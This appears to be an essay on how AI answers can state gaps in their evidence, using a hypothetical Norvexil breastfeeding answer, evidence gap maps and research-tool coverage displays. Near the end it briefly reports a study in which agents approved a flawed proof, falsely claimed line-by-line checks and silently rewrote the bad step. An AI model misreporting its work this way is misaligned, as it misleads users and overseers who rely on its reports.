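| Named gap and coverage statement | One tablet of Norvexil relieves hay fever for about 24 hours and may make you drowsy. I found nothing on whether it passes into breast milk, so I can't tell you whether it is safe for your baby. I read the manufacturer's leaflet and searched one database on drugs and breastfeeding. I did not search medical journals. A pharmacist can check further or suggest a treatment with better evidence. |

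The hedge comes at the start, but the sentence about breast milk is worded as confidently as before. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, many people accepted wrong answers despite a similar hedge. The mother might also doubt the claim about drowsiness, which is well supported.

The marks are on the right sentences, but the reader still sees an invented claim and a plausible reason for it. A system that scored each sentence separately might also shade only the last sentence and leave the "Yes" unmarked.

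An answer that names the gap leaves out the claim. If the claim is true, the mother misses a correct answer and may put up with hay fever unnecessarily, but she knows exactly what to ask the pharmacist.

The wording of the gap matters too. "There is no evidence that Norvexil harms babies" would also be true, but it would be just as true if researchers had tested hundreds of mothers and found no harm. It is like a map that marks an unvisited courtyard the same way as one where a surveyor found no tree. "I found nothing on whether it passes into breast milk" is much harder to misread.

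### Do marks make the rest look checked?

Two experiments suggest that marking doubtful material can backfire. In Song and Szafir's experiment, participants rated data quality higher when graphs showed estimates with connected error bars than when they left gaps open, even when the estimates were false zeros. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, shading improbable words made participants agree with the AI more, by about the same amount whether the AI was right or wrong.

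Readers may take marks as a sign that somebody has checked the material, and so trust it more, especially the parts without marks. This could explain both results. Links that nobody opens may raise trust for a similar reason.

The details of the graph experiment fit this explanation poorly. Graphs that broke the line around the error bars scored much lower for quality than graphs that kept it connected, although both marked the same estimates. An unbroken line may simply look more complete. Every line graph that filled the gaps also marked the estimates in some way, so the experiment cannot show whether marked estimates look better than unmarked ones.

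Marks do not always raise trust, either. Li and Aral found that highlights showing a model's certainty lowered trust in it. This is hard to explain if readers take any mark as a sign of care.

The result for shaded words has other possible explanations. Most words in a fluent answer are fairly probable, so most of the text would have been pale or unshaded, and readers may have taken that as a good score for the whole answer. The result could also be due to chance. Separate causes therefore seem more likely than a shared one.

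An experiment could help decide between two explanations for the effect. If readers think the marks show that somebody checked the answer, the effect should shrink when they learn that software added the marks automatically. If they are reacting to how much of the text is pale, it should shrink when more of the text is dark.

### A grid with room for what is missing

The map still shows where the unsurveyed Berlin courtyard is, but a paragraph about Norvexil can't show that breastfeeding is missing until somebody decides that the answer should cover it. *Grounded and Transparent Response Generation for Conversational Information-Seeking Systems* (2024), an outline of doctoral research, lists as an open problem how a system can state its confidence in the passages it has found without knowing the scope of a complete answer.

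One solution is to list in advance what a full answer must contain. *LifeSearch* (2026), a test of AI research agents, lists about 20 requirements for each task. Graders can then see when a fluent report has covered the broad topic but left out figures, dates or sources the task asked for.

A chatbot facing a new question has no ready-made list of what its answer should cover, so it must write one. Chin (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Deep Research with Large Language Models*, describes a system that marks each part of a question as covered, partly covered or missing, then searches again to fill the gaps. Chin reports that the extra searches made answers 14% more complete. But if the system's list omits a relevant topic, such as breastfeeding, the system will not mark that topic as missing.

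Since about 2010, researchers have used evidence gap maps to show what is missing from fields of research. *Evidence Gap Maps as a Tool for Evidence-Informed Decision-Making* (Acosta, Kang and Shisler, 2025) describes these maps as grids of interventions and outcomes, and presents two new ones, on policing and transport. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which studies whether development programmes work, created the format. In 3ie's maps, a larger bubble in a cell means more evidence, and the colours distinguish types of study (3ie, 2024).

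*'Gap maps' show the holes in development evidence* describes a 3ie map of education research. For merit scholarships, the map's grid showed evidence on school attendance and cognitive skills, but none on health or child labour. An article on scholarships could leave out child labour without anyone noticing, whereas the grid has an empty cell for it.

An empty cell is informative only if someone has searched properly. The Campbell Collaboration, a network that publishes reviews of social research, says map-makers must define the question, search comprehensively, select studies by explicit criteria and code them systematically (White, Albers and colleagues, 2020, *Guidance for producing a Campbell evidence and gap map*).

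A cell full of studies can also mislead readers. *Interventions to increase youth employment*, a map of research on job programmes, warns that such maps show what evidence exists but not what the studies found. Ten studies in a cell might all have found that the programme failed.

Readers can also mistake one kind of gap for another. *PROTOCOL*, a plan for a map of road-safety research, distinguishes gaps that need new primary studies from gaps that need a new review of existing studies. A map cell may contain no review even when many studies exist on its topic.

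In *Testing Usability of the Eye Health Evidence Gap Map*, Virendrakumar, Swain and colleagues (2020) recruited ten people, mostly clinicians and researchers, to try their map of cataract research, and nine finished. All the participants found the gaps easily, but six said that randomised trials could fill some of them. The map included only systematic reviews, so an empty space did not mean that nobody had run a trial.

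The codes were harder to understand than the empty spaces. Participants struggled to separate the strength of a finding from the quality of the methods behind it, and only one noticed the key at the bottom that explained the abbreviations. The test was easier than ordinary use because one task told people to look for gaps, and at least five participants had used such maps before. It shows that people can find empty spaces when asked, but doesn't show whether they would notice them unprompted.

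The people who draw a map's grid decide which gaps it can show. In *What are the methodological characteristics of evidence and gap maps?*, Fredlund, Rogers and colleagues (2024) reviewed 145 studies that produced such maps and found that only a third discussed gaps in their methods. They then made a gap map of these maps, with a row for each research field. To keep the grid from being mostly empty, they left out fields where they had found no maps, so the grid doesn't show those gaps. They also found little research on whether evidence and gap maps help people make decisions.

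The grid would be easiest to use in chatbot answers on subjects where people broadly agree on the headings. An answer about a drug could go through dose, side effects, interactions, pregnancy, breastfeeding and use by children, and list any headings for which the system found nothing. The grid would be harder to use for a question such as why the Roman Empire fell, because there is no agreed list of headings.

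### What "nothing found" is worth

Some AI research tools already list what they looked for and failed to find. The clearest example is Paperguide's *Research Gap Finder*, which sorts papers into a grid and runs extra searches for each thin or empty area. Its reports have a section called "Negative evidence" that lists those searches and their results. The reports also list suspected gaps that proved false, with the papers that filled them. This comes from the company's own description, which includes no test with readers.

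Elsevier's *How deep is your deep research?* describes a similar product, LeapSpace. LeapSpace's reports state their scope, assumptions and limitations, and users can see what LeapSpace searched.

An independent review gives a better idea of how much such a record can show. Tay (2025), in *A 2025 Deep Dive of Consensus*, examined the Deep Search mode of Consensus, a search tool for academic papers. For one question, the tool displayed a diagram of these steps:

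1. It ran 20 queries and a citation search, which together found 1,047 papers.
2. It removed 333 that were duplicates or had no abstract.
3. It removed another 141 with low relevance, leaving 573.
4. It used the top 50 for its report.

A reader can see that the report did not use 523 apparently relevant papers, but not why they ranked below the others. Tay also asked a question on which no literature existed, and the tool correctly declined to answer.

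A rival tool, Undermind, showed coverage as one number. In *Undermind.ai is now available for Postgraduates, Faculty, and Staff*, Ratmelia (2024) describes this "discovery progress" score, which estimates the share of relevant papers found so far, and advises users to extend the search if it is low. In *Undermind.ai platform has been revamped with the Undermind Projects Feature*, Tay (2026) reported a major redesign in May 2026, so the display may have changed.

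The share of relevant papers that a search usually finds determines how much a failed search means. Let e be the chance, before searching, that a relevant study exists, and r the chance that the search would find it if it did. After a search that finds nothing, the chance that the study exists is

e(1 − r) / [e(1 − r) + (1 − e)]

Ratmelia wrote that Undermind might find 30% to 80% of all relevant papers, depending on the topic. Suppose there is a 50% chance that somebody has studied Norvexil in breast milk. If Undermind typically finds 80% of relevant papers, a failed search lowers that chance to about 17%. If it typically finds 30%, a failed search lowers the chance only to about 41%. "I found nothing" reads the same in both cases, so a coverage statement should also indicate how thorough the search was.

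*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that had to estimate the climate impact of argan oil. After one search failed to find how much energy it takes to extract the oil, the agent used figures for rapeseed and coconut instead. The log contains no results from the standard databases for such data. The agent listed the substitution among its limitations, but a reader would also need to know that it stopped looking after one search.

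A hydrographic office bases its ratings on survey records, while a confidence score is often the model's own estimate. A coverage statement can also be based on records, because software can log every search an agent runs and every page it opens. The agent's own account is less reliable. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which models reviewed a mathematical proof with a defective step. In some reports, the agent approved the proof and claimed to have checked it line by line, but had restated the bad step in its correct form without mentioning the change.

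It would therefore be safer for software to write the coverage statement from the log. Even then, the statement could accurately record only that the agent had opened a document. In the proof test, the agents had the defective file and still missed the error.

### Where to put the gap

People can scan a map in any order, and a hatched area may catch their eye at once. They usually read an answer from the top and may stop halfway, so they can miss a coverage statement at the end or reach it after making up their minds. Late information can still be useful. Gehlbach and colleagues' participants used the missing arguments after reading them in a second article, although the researchers had given them that article.

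A long coverage statement, such as a detailed list of databases, might raise readers' confidence without improving their judgment, as longer explanations did in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments. A system could keep the statement to a line or two and link to the full search log. Most readers will not open the link, just as most navigators left the reliability layer switched off, so the answer has to state the gap in coverage.

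The best place to state a gap is probably where the reader expects the missing fact. The last version of the Norvexil answer opens instead with what the leaflet covers, so a mother who stopped after the first sentence would learn that the tablets may make her drowsy, but nothing about her baby. Since she asked about breastfeeding, the answer should begin by saying that the system found nothing on it.
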